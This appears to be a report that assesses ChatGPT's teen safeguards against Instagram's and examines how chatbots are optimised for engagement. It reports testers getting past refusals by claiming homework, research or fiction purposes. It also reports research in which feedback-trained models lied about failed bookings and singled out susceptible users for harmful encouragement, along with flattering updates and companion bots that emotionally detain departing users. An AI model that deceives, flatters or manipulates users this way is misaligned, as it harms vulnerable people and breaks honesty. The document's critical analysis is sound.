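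The length of exposure also matters, and Instagram's record on it is clearly worse. Instagram had more than a billion monthly users for over six years before it introduced Teen Accounts, or at least six billion user-years. ChatGPT would not have reached four billion user-years even with a billion users from its first day.

These totals cover users of all ages, and both products already had some protection. ChatGPT had filters for everyone from the start, and Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default in July 2021. On balance, OpenAI was faster than Meta, but by less than the dates alone suggest, and it was slow for a company that could have copied existing tools.

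### How many children use chatbots?

In the United States, 64% of teenagers say they have used an AI chatbot, according to Pew Research Center figures quoted by Huamani and Ortutay. The most common uses are looking things up and getting help with schoolwork. About 12% have used one for emotional support or advice.

British figures are higher and more recent. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Among children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from Children of the Digital Age, reports that 53% of those users used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The two surveys used different age groups and questions, so they don't show that British children are keener on chatbots than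 American ones.

Ofcom's sample also includes children aged 8 to 12, who are too young to use ChatGPT under its terms. A 10-year-old who wants an account has to claim to be older, and will get the teen version only if they claim to be between 13 and 17 or the age prediction system identifies them as under 18.

Estimates of emotional use vary widely with the wording. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* draws on a survey of nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. Roughly a third of those in the US and Brazil frequently used chatbots to role-play, express thoughts and feelings, or socialise. That category is much broader than seeking company, since it includes fantasy role-play. ABC News cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study for the claim that more than 70% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship. The Pew and Ofcom figures are probably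 a better guide to how many children knowingly go to a chatbot for comfort, though they will miss a child who started with homework and ended up talking about a friend.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for over three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This low average suggests that most teenagers use ChatGPT as a tool. But 2% of a million teenagers is still 20,000. The figures can also cover only users OpenAI has identified as teenagers, and those who pass as adults may behave differently.

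### Does age prediction notice a 13-year-old?

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction on several accounts registered with an age of 19. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and outside school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but no account switched to the teen version.

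This doesn't give an error rate, because the testers used only a few accounts. All of them were also new, which may have given the model less to go on. OpenAI might have a reason not to act on a single statement of age, since adults write fiction and ask questions for their children. But the testers stated their age more than once and supported it with a week of conversation typical of a schoolchild. In September 2025 OpenAI had promised to give users the under-18 version when it was unsure of their age, so either the model confidently classified these accounts as adult or OpenAI was not keeping its promise.

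*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) argues for faster detection or stronger age checks before anyone gets access. Fowler works with the institute, which wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until its protections improve. But such a ban wouldn't affect a teenager who had already registered as an adult.

### Do the alerts reach parents?

Two groups tested the parental alerts in the autumn of 2026. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers in serious danger from suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers made the danger explicit early on, but no parent received an alert.

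OpenAI objected that alerts can take several hours to start working after two accounts are linked, so most of the conversations had probably ended before alerts were working, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. This is a serious objection to part of the test, but the institute replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that those parents received no alerts either.

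The second test avoids the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, linked a parent's account to that of a supposed 13-year-old in each of four countries: the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. After waiting at least a day, researchers asked the same 30 questions from each child's account between 13 and 16 October. The British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian ones received none, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test, Brinsa reports.

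| Test | Linked teen accounts | Time linked | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen | Under three hours for some, longer for others | None |
| Same institute, before the teen version | One | Weeks | Two, one after three hours and one after three days |
| Same institute, with the teen version | One | Weeks | Two, each within the hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm | Four | At least a day | Three, on two of the accounts |

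The institute concluded from its own results that alerts seem to depend on weeks of troubling conversations, not on how alarming any one of them is. The British and Irish results count against this, because the researchers had created those accounts only that month. It seems more likely that the system catches some dangerous conversations and misses others, for reasons outsiders can't see. The software might have failed to flag the American and Canadian chats, or a reviewer might have looked at them and decided against an alert.

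Four accounts are also far too few to estimate how often alerts fail. Even if they were a random sample, two failures out of four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. But the tests do show that a parent can't assume nothing is wrong just because no alert has arrived.

Some teenagers will stop asking difficult questions if they think every one of them goes to a parent, and some are in danger from a parent. These risks could be a reason to set a high threshold for alerts, but they can't easily justify different outcomes for the same questions in Dublin and Toronto.

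### How does ChatGPT answer a teenager in danger?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, as it was then called, tested ChatGPT in 2025, before any of the teen protections existed. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. According to ABC News, ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised help with it. It often supplied a crisis hotline too. When it refused, researchers could get round the refusal by inventing a harmless reason for asking, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. In a larger run, the group judged more than half of 1,200 replies to be dangerous.

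The group's October 2026 test is the closest to a repeat on the teen version. Researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming they needed the answer for homework, research or fiction. They got harmful answers to 49 of these too, for a total of 98 out of 120 (82%).

The two tests used different questions and procedures, so the fall from more than half to 41% doesn't show progress. The researchers also chose hard topics and kept pushing, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that ordinary teenagers usually get dangerous answers. But teenagers can keep pushing too, and those who do may be among the most at risk. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and that the method isn't applied consistently to other companies' products.

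The Youth AI Safety Institute provides a better measure of change. Its testers ran hundreds of mental health prompts on teen accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the teen version arrived. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a referral to a source of help.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before the teen version | With the teen version |
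|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six prompts and may well be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it was concentrated in a few conditions. The share of replies that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% for depression, but only from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. Common Sense Media (2025) had similarly found that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other conditions.

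These changes don't prove that the teen version made ChatGPT worse, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute also didn't check how often its scorers agreed. Its clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a supposed 13-year-old hide an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor. Among replies on substance use that called for a referral, 58% named a hotline, up from 4%.

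Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls, and the Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it rates. If anything, those ties would seem to favour leniency, but it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

### Friendliness and breaks

ChatGPT followed the clearest of the new behaviour rules by refusing every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play, but it had also done so before August. The rules about feelings and dependence made little visible difference. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, most replies about friendship were much the same before and after the launch, and some were almost identical. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it expressed sympathy for their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It turned down a tester who confessed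 to a crush, then offered to keep chatting. Yet when another tester asked whether ChatGPT was cheating on her, it answered as if it were her partner.

A classifier can fairly easily enforce a rule against the word "love". It is much harder to build one that distinguishes kindness from an invitation to depend on the chatbot, and training that rewards pleasant replies will tend to blur the two. A poor result six weeks after launch is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and the teen version as a whole still fits "adopted under pressure". If OpenAI keeps advertising the rule about dependence without fixing its enforcement, "claimed but not applied" will be the fairer verdict on that rule.

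Break reminders, which Instagram has offered since 2021, appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, each time in a conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none, so the reminders apparently depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a teenager spends chatting.

As evidence that the reminders work, OpenAI reports that nearly half of the teenagers who saw one paused or ended the conversation within five minutes, according to 凤凰网. The figure means little without a comparison, because some of them would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could measure the effect with an A/B test that withholds the reminder from a random group of teenagers. It already runs other kinds of comparisons. During one test conversation about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT asked the supposed teenager which of two replies she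 preferred.

### Instagram's own teen tools

Some of the features OpenAI copied had not worked well on Instagram. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, published an audit of Instagram's teen safety tools with university researchers and campaign groups. The team could test 47 of the 53 tools it listed, using accounts that posed as teenagers and as adults who might contact them. It judged that eight worked as described, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and the other 30 (64%) were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta said the audit misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact.

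In both the audit and the ChatGPT tests, testers found some safeguards that a parent would reasonably believe were working but that failed when someone used the product as a teenager might. These results can't be used to rank the two companies, because a tool that blocks messages from strangers and one that detects despair are not equally hard to build.

Béjar's audit had been public for eleven months when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, so OpenAI had good reason to test its features in the same way and publish the results. OpenAI has started to publish some tests of how its models treat under-18s. It says these cover the chatbot's answers on subjects such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. It does not mention testing whether age prediction finds a child who registered as an adult, or whether an alert reaches a parent.

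## How does optimising for engagement change a chatbot?

Break reminders and parental alerts don't change how a chatbot talks, which depends mostly on its training. If that training rewarded whatever kept users typing, the chatbot will already have been talking in that way for 150 messages before a reminder set at that point appears.

Social media software predicts how likely a user is to like, share or linger over other people's posts, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It can put an angry post above a dull one, but it can't rewrite the dull one. It influences content only indirectly, because people learn from their likes what to post next. A chatbot company can use the same kind of prediction to change what its chatbot writes. If users tend to write back after a compliment, the company can make the chatbot more complimentary.

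It can do this by training the model on users' reactions, or by building several versions and keeping whichever one brings most people back.

### Training on approval

Most chatbots learn their conversational style partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate sample replies, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. It can then score millions of replies that nobody has read. Over many rounds, the company adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

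At first, the raters were mainly paid contractors following instructions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) explains why companies are drawn to ratings from users instead, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. These ratings are free and arrive continuously, and a chatbot that pleases its users is good for business.

In simplified form, the reward for a reply is a weighted sum:

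$$R = (1 - w)\,Q + w\,A$$

Here *Q* is the reply's quality by the company's own standards, *A* is the user's approval, and *w* is the weight on approval, between 0 and 1. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding after an argument. A candid reply suggests he apologise, and a flattering one assures him he did what was right for him. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward when *w* = 0.2 | Reward when *w* = 0.4 |
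|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply wins once *w*, the weight on approval, passes one third. The company could raise *w* that far without wanting a flatterer, perhaps in response to users' complaints that the chatbot seems cold.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being too flattering. That autumn, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models told them they were not at fault 51% of the time.

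Cheng and her team then asked 800 people to discuss one of their own quarrels with a chatbot for eight rounds, and randomly gave them either a flattering version or a more candid one. Those who got the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The team recorded intentions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether people later apologised or used the chatbot again. But because the versions were assigned at random, the differences are unlikely to be due to one group having more people who like flattery.

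The 9% matters for the formula because it suggests that human raters can't separate quality from approval. If raters overestimated the flattering reply's quality by 9% in the example above, that reply would score higher once *w* passed about 27%, instead of 33%. A company could therefore lower the weight on approval and still reward some flattery through the quality score.

### Finding the susceptible users

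Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained on user feedback could do worse than flatter everyone alike. They took a small model from Meta that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when its booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted permission to take drugs or steal.

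Most real users would presumably object to being told to relapse, so the team made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to identify those users from cues in what they had written about themselves, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earned the highest score because encouraging everyone would have displeased the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would have displeased the 2%.

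When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the resulting model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to help, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out the worst conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

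No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. It is unknown whether any commercial chatbot has learned to single out susceptible users. A company that tracked only average scores might not notice if its chatbot had.

### XiaoIce and Chai

A company can also optimise for engagement without changing how it trains a chatbot, by choosing between finished versions. Suppose it gives a candid version to 10,000 new users and a flattering version to another 10,000. After a month, 3,000 people are still using the candid version and 3,150 the flattering one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so the company releases the flattering version.

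Two makers of companion chatbots have openly described pursuing engagement. The first was Microsoft, which launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team optimised the chatbot for the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in August 2016, and was still 23 two years later. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in the team's study.

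The team averaged this figure over one to six months because it knew a chatbot could easily inflate it in the short term. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may get a few extra turns at first but lose the user permanently. The team also gave XiaoIce skills for what it called deep engagement. One of the most popular, Comforting Me for 33 Days, started when the software detected extremely negative feelings in a user, and ran in more than 50 million sessions.

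These figures come from usage logs, and users were not randomly assigned to versions. Later versions also had voice calls, image recognition and users in new countries, so the increase to 23 can't be attributed to any one change.

Zhou and colleagues warned that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations, and that users might become addicted after chatting for a very long time. One text conversation in China had lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. XiaoIce therefore ended each session after 30 minutes to force a short break, and could suggest going to bed to someone starting a long chat at two in the morning. It did this years before ChatGPT had break reminders, so a company developing a chatbot in 2022 could have taken the idea from an earlier chatbot rather than from Instagram.

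The second company is Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In March 2023, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that engagement is the critical thing to optimise in a social chatbot. Their method worked as follows:

1. Software went through millions of past replies and marked each one as engaging or not, judging by whether the user kept writing or asked for a different reply.
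2. A reward model learned to predict these marks.
3. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

The underlying chatbot stayed the same, but a reward model selected the drafts most likely to keep users talking, and users saw only those. In A/B tests on real users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. That gives a popular app an advantage over a small one, because its users produce more data every day. Training on users' star ratings never lengthened conversations by more than 10%, so users' behaviour was a better guide to what would keep them talking than their stated preferences.

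Chai followed new users of different chatbot versions for 30 days. The changes below are relative to a version with no reward model, so a 30% increase could mean that 13 people in 100 stayed instead of 10.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
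| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Chai's paper is a rough draft, with placeholders where some numbers should be, but its tests were large and randomised. They are good evidence that choosing replies for engagement increases it, but Chai didn't measure whether users were better off.

The table also shows that long conversations and frequent return visits don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's discontinued chatbot Zo, found that people who had very long sessions returned for fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, but Chai's experiment supports the same conclusion. A company that tunes its chatbot for return visits could therefore truthfully say that it doesn't maximise time spent.

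XiaoIce launched before most people saw anything wrong with maximising engagement. Chai doesn't have that excuse, because it published its method eighteen months after the first stories based on Frances Haugen's documents. Chai's verdict on the lesson about time spent and return visits is "not attempted".

### What happens when a user says goodbye

If engagement has shaped a companion chatbot, the effect should be visible when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the user's messages. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the chatbot's reply.

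Many of the companions made an emotional appeal when the user said goodbye. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted that they had something left to tell, and a few role-played grabbing the user's arm. Such appeals followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never made one.

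Chai had been the most open about wanting engagement, yet its rate of appeals was the lowest of the five. The audit can't show where the appeals came from. A company might have trained its chatbots to make them, or the chatbots might have been imitating clingy lovers in fiction. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters.

The appeals delay people who are trying to leave. In a randomised experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. Participants who got a polite farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Those who got a needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") sent 0.93. Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people carried on, but enjoyment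 didn't. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute and a half is a small effect, and the participants were paid volunteers in a single session. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. A team that measured only how long people stayed after saying goodbye would keep a reply that it might well remove if it also measured retention.

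### Liking it less and missing it more

Short experiments can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran a longer one, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it replies. The team found a pattern in those numbers associated with seeking a relationship through jokes, simulated emotion and personal interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer and subtracting it made the model colder, so the team could set the dose as in a drug trial.

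Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with one of five levels of warmth, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Across the month, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference grew, largely in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

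Companies often judge replies one at a time, or compare versions over a few days. If this result holds more widely, both practices lead them to overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later on. Kirk and colleagues also found that moderate warmth was the most appealing and that extreme warmth put people off. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth too, so a company that tuned its chatbot for appeal would end up close to the setting that attached people most, even if it didn't intend to make anyone dependent.

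Commercial models may be becoming more relationship-seeking. In an automated test of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, scores for this trait rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

### The heaviest users

The best-known research on heavy use comes from two linked studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral, practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical.

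*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second study, a trial with 981 adults. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. Because the assignment was random, this difference can be attributed to the mode of conversation.

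The finding that attracted the most attention is weaker. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but they chose how long to chat. The researchers accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which answers the simplest objection, that lonely people chat more, but doesn't rule out the effect of changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also turn to ChatGPT more often, even if ChatGPT did no harm.

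For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This result has a similar problem. The voices also changed how much people talked, so comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain the fall.

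To find out whether long use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people use a chatbot, for instance by setting a daily limit for a random half of the heavy users who volunteer. OpenAI could run such a trial more easily than anyone else.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively. Some of them were probably unhappy before they started, since people with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Across the whole sample, however, more intensive users reported higher well-being, which suggests that time spent is a poor warning sign on its own.

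Romantic chatbots may not be the only AI companions to worry about. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched 248,830 Reddit posts for descriptions of life with AI companions. Signs of disruption to daily life or relationships appeared more often with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with most other kinds. The researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post and did not diagnose addiction. Still, rules aimed only at flirtatious chatbots would not protect users who can't make decisions without a chatbot coach.

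| Evidence | What researchers assigned at random | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce's logs | Nothing | Longer sessions in later versions |
| Chai's tests | How the app chose replies | Nothing on well-being |
| Advice on quarrels | Flattering or candid replies | How often leading models flatter |
| Goodbyes | The chatbot's reply | How often apps make emotional appeals |
| British four-week trial | Warmth of the model | Trends across 100 models |
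| OpenAI and MIT trial | Text or voice, and topic | Time spent, and its link with loneliness and dependence |
| Character.AI survey | Nothing | Companionship use and well-being |
| Reddit posts | Nothing | Signs of addiction by type of companion |

### How much of this is social media again?

Optimising a chatbot for engagement works in much the same way as optimising a recommendation system. Williams and colleagues note that recommendation systems already learn from live users in repeated rounds, and they expect similar commercial incentives to influence how language models are trained. In both cases, average results can hide serious effects on a minority of users.

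Optimising a chatbot for engagement applies an existing method to something new, its conversation with the user. The chatbot can tailor a sentence to what a vulnerable user told it last week, and it can reply when she says goodbye, an opportunity a social media feed doesn't have.

In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue that companion apps borrow rewards and engagement loops from social media, but that many of them sell continuity, with customers paying to keep a relationship going. They interviewed 20 long-term users and found that people often recognised the risks and carried on, so safeguards that rely on warnings may not work well. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, add that these relationships have no natural end. A companion chatbot doesn't move away or get busy as a friend might, and it is available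 for as long as the company runs it. Knox and colleagues suggest that optimising for engagement may be one cause of this, though they call their account speculative.

Users' attachment to a chatbot makes design mistakes harder to undo. Hardly anyone grieves when Instagram removes like counts from a teenager's feed, but some users described losing someone they loved when Replika removed erotic role-play, and later when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A company that trains its chatbot to encourage less attachment may distress the people it is trying to protect, at least for a while, and their complaints will look like evidence that the old version was better.

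But chatbot companies have an option that the platforms lacked, because the technique that makes a model warmer can also make it cooler. In the British trial, people rated the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and found them more engaging as the weeks went by. So a company might lose little by choosing a cooler chatbot, as long as it didn't base the decision on the first conversation.

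## Did OpenAI avoid competing for attention, as it said it would?

OpenAI has promised more clearly than its rivals not to build a product around holding people's attention. Reporters have also documented its internal decisions unusually well, so readers can compare what its executives said with what its staff were measuring and releasing at the time.

### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee whose members repeatedly brought up social media. Dick Durbin said Congress had given online platforms breathing space, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake. Josh Hawley asked whether AI would intensify the fight for people's attention. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman agreed that this was a worry but said OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model" and wasn't trying to get people to use its products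 more. He added that OpenAI would love people to use ChatGPT less because it didn't have enough GPUs, the chips that run its models.

Jon Ossoff warned Altman about companies that design their products to maximize engagement, including from children. "We try to design systems that do not maximize for engagement," Altman replied, and he contrasted OpenAI with social media that depends on advertising. Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry ads. Altman didn't rule it out but said he preferred subscriptions.

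A chip shortage was a poor basis for a lasting promise, because a company that is short of chips buys more. OpenAI had a better reason for caution in its experience with Replika, one of its customers. During the 2020 dispute over Replika, OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Gretchen Krueger, who had tested the model behind Replika, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries in 2025 that there were risks in training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back. Hindsight may have sharpened her point, but OpenAI could have learned about dependence from Replika without the example of Instagram.

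By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had also begun to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, through an audience measurement firm it hired in early 2023. Nick Turley, a product manager who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and later became head of ChatGPT. He recalled that the tracking was controversial because colleagues who cared about impressive research asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

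A company can count visits without trying to maximise them, and one short of chips needs to forecast demand. Altman's testimony may well have been accurate in May 2023. It became harder to defend once OpenAI used the counts to help decide which chatbot people got.

### The update called HH

By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. That month Turley oversaw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidates and ran A/B tests on real users with the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

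HH did worse with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tested candidate versions by talking to them. A member of the team said HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going, and it praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of its flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

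A week after releasing the update, OpenAI published a fairly frank account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes, including ones to memory, had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

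The invented example of the man who skipped his sister's wedding shows how that can happen. In that example, the flattering reply won once the weight on users' approval passed one third. Suppose the weight starts at 0.20 and three changes each raise it by 0.05. An engineer who tests any one of them alone gets a weight of 0.25, and the candid reply still wins. When the company combines all three, the weight is 0.35 and the flattering reply wins, even though no change caused flattery when tested alone.

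OpenAI could have caught the problem by testing the combined model for sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured this. Its own rules prohibited models from flattering users, and its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI's managers had good scores, a successful A/B test and a few experts who thought something was slightly wrong. They relied on the scores and the A/B test, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call".

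OpenAI explained the release by saying that the people who tried HH liked it. It listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but, unlike the employees, didn't mention that HH had brought people back more often.

OpenAI also said that it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced responses". That version, called GG, had come out in late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had just publicly complained were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI made GG the default again, though it was only less sycophantic than the version it replaced, because the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

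Some of this counts in OpenAI's favour. HH had to do well on intelligence and safety before the A/B test, so the company wasn't maximising return visits alone. It also disclosed its mistake within a week, whereas Meta released its research on teenage girls only after Haugen had leaked it. But HH closely resembles the red badge on the app icon described at the start of this report. OpenAI's staff ran a test, found that more people came back with HH, and released it without intending to make anyone dependent.

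OpenAI promised to block future releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to add tests for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), by four former government technologists, pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. If the new tests operate as described, they count as "adopted under pressure", since they followed a public embarrassment.

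### A narrower promise

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It said it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

Altman had told senators that OpenAI wasn't trying to get people to use its product more and more. The August promise was much narrower and left OpenAI free to pursue return visits, the measure on which HH had done well.

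Three invented users show what that number captures.

| User | Minutes a week | Days active in the week | Did ChatGPT help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a recipe every evening | 14 | 7 | Yes |
| Talks for five hours every night and sleeps badly | 2,100 | 7 | Probably not |
| Settles a tax question on Monday | 30 | 1 | Yes |

A team that judges ChatGPT by time spent will value the second user most. A team that judges it by daily visits won't, but it will still consider the second user as great a success as the first, and the third a disappointment.

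OpenAI is right that most people go back to a tool because it works, so return visits are a decent measure of usefulness for a search engine or a calculator. They are a worse measure for a chatbot that some people treat as a friend, because people also come back out of loneliness or habit. OpenAI could separate these cases by studying its heaviest users separately, or by asking people a month later whether the time had been worth it. It said in August that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

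The company also argues that subscriptions align its interests with its users' because people will keep paying only if ChatGPT helps them. Subscriptions do give it a reason not to waste subscribers' time, but people will also pay to keep a companion they feel unable to give up.

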